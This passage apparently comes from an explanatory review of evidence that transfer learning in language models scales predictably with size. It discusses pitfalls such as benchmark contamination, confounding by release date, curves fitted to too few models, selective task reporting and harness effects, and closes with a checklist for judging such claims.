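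Source data may already contain examples of the target domain, so Hernandez and colleagues checked their English text for hidden Python. Such examples can make transfer appear to grow with model size when larger models also train on more text. If 0.3% of web text is Python, 10 billion tokens contain 30 million tokens of Python and a trillion contain 3 billion. A larger model trained on the trillion tokens would do better at Python even if nothing it learned from English carried over.

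Test questions can also leak into training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They compared models released before the competition, which could not have trained on its questions, with later models that had similar scores on an older mathematics test. The later models did slightly better on AIME 2025 than expected, but with 90 models the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The team found no clear evidence of contamination but could not rule out a modest amount.

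Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using the test's own questions, for example by adding thousands of other multiple-choice science questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) call this training on the test task. According to Zhang and colleagues, it can make scores look more predictable while mixing the effect of scale with that of release date. In a study of transfer, it could make one model look better at science when it has only learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Giving every model the same preparation before the test would reduce the problem.

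### Newer models, short curves and chosen tasks

Public models of different sizes usually also differ in age, data and training method. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the start and end of their data, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Anyone who compared an old small model with a new large one would therefore mistake gains from these other differences for effects of size.

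Forecasts can also fail when the curve is fitted to too few models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family and extended it to the 32-billion-parameter model. The curve predicted a score of nearly 100% on competition mathematics, but the model scored 12%. Both small models had scored close to zero, so almost any curve would have fitted their scores.

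Repeated runs improve forecasts, as the work on random seeds suggested. When van Adrichem and colleagues used hints from a stronger model to forecast Delphi's GSM8K score, their average error was 3.3 points with up to three seeds at each amount of computation, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seed.

Choosing tasks after seeing the results can also create an apparent trend. Suppose model size has no effect on any of 46 tasks, and a team tests four sizes on each. Four random scores have a 1 in 24 chance of rising at every step, so about two of the tasks would improve steadily by chance, and a paper that reported only those two would look convincing. Leaving out tasks on which every model scores near zero is more defensible, but a law fitted to the rest is little help in predicting when transfer will appear on the omitted ones.

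### One model with two scores

The harness, the software that runs a test on a model, can also affect the model's score. Lourie and colleagues excluded one test, SIQA, from their analysis because an early version of the harness used for some of Gadre and colleagues' results had wrong answers for SIQA.

A harness can affect a model's score even when it contains no mistakes. For example, a hypothetical test might use unfamiliar games to measure whether a model can apply what it learned elsewhere. One harness shows the model only the current position, while another also keeps a record of its earlier moves. If the same model scores 60% with the first and 95% with the second, the 35-point difference is due to the harness rather than model size.

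Both scores would be informative, since people use models together with software. But a curve that mixed scores from the two harnesses could show or hide a jump for reasons unrelated to size.

### A checklist for claims of predictable transfer

These questions can help in judging a claim that transfer scales predictably with model size:

1. Is there a baseline of the same size without the earlier training, and did the researchers tune it equally well?
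2. Do the training data, method, prompts and harness stay the same while size changes?
3. Does the trend survive a switch to another reasonable unit?
4. Did the researchers make the forecast before seeing the largest models, and how much larger were those than the models in the fit?
5. How many sizes and random seeds support the curve, and how many constants does it have?
6. Did they look for target data in the source, and give every model the same practice with the test format?
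7. Did they report every task they tried?
8. Is the forecasting error small compared with the transfer itself? An error of 4 points is acceptable if transfer is 30 points and useless if it is 3.

### Whether larger models are easier to forecast

None of the studies described so far directly tests reading (c), the claim that forecasts of transfer improve as models grow. A test would need pre-trained and from-scratch models at many sizes, with several seeds each, and a forecast for each size made only from much smaller models.

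The nearest evidence concerns loss in very small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Larger models therefore depended less on the choice of settings, which should make their loss easier to predict. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts of task scores became reliable only above an amount of computation that varied by task. This result is consistent with reading (c), but they did not keep the ratio between the small models and the target constant.

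Any improvement in forecasts would probably be uneven. As with a threshold, forecasts would get worse as models approached the steep part of the score curve and better once they had passed it. By then, the baseline may also be close to a perfect score, leaving little transfer to forecast.
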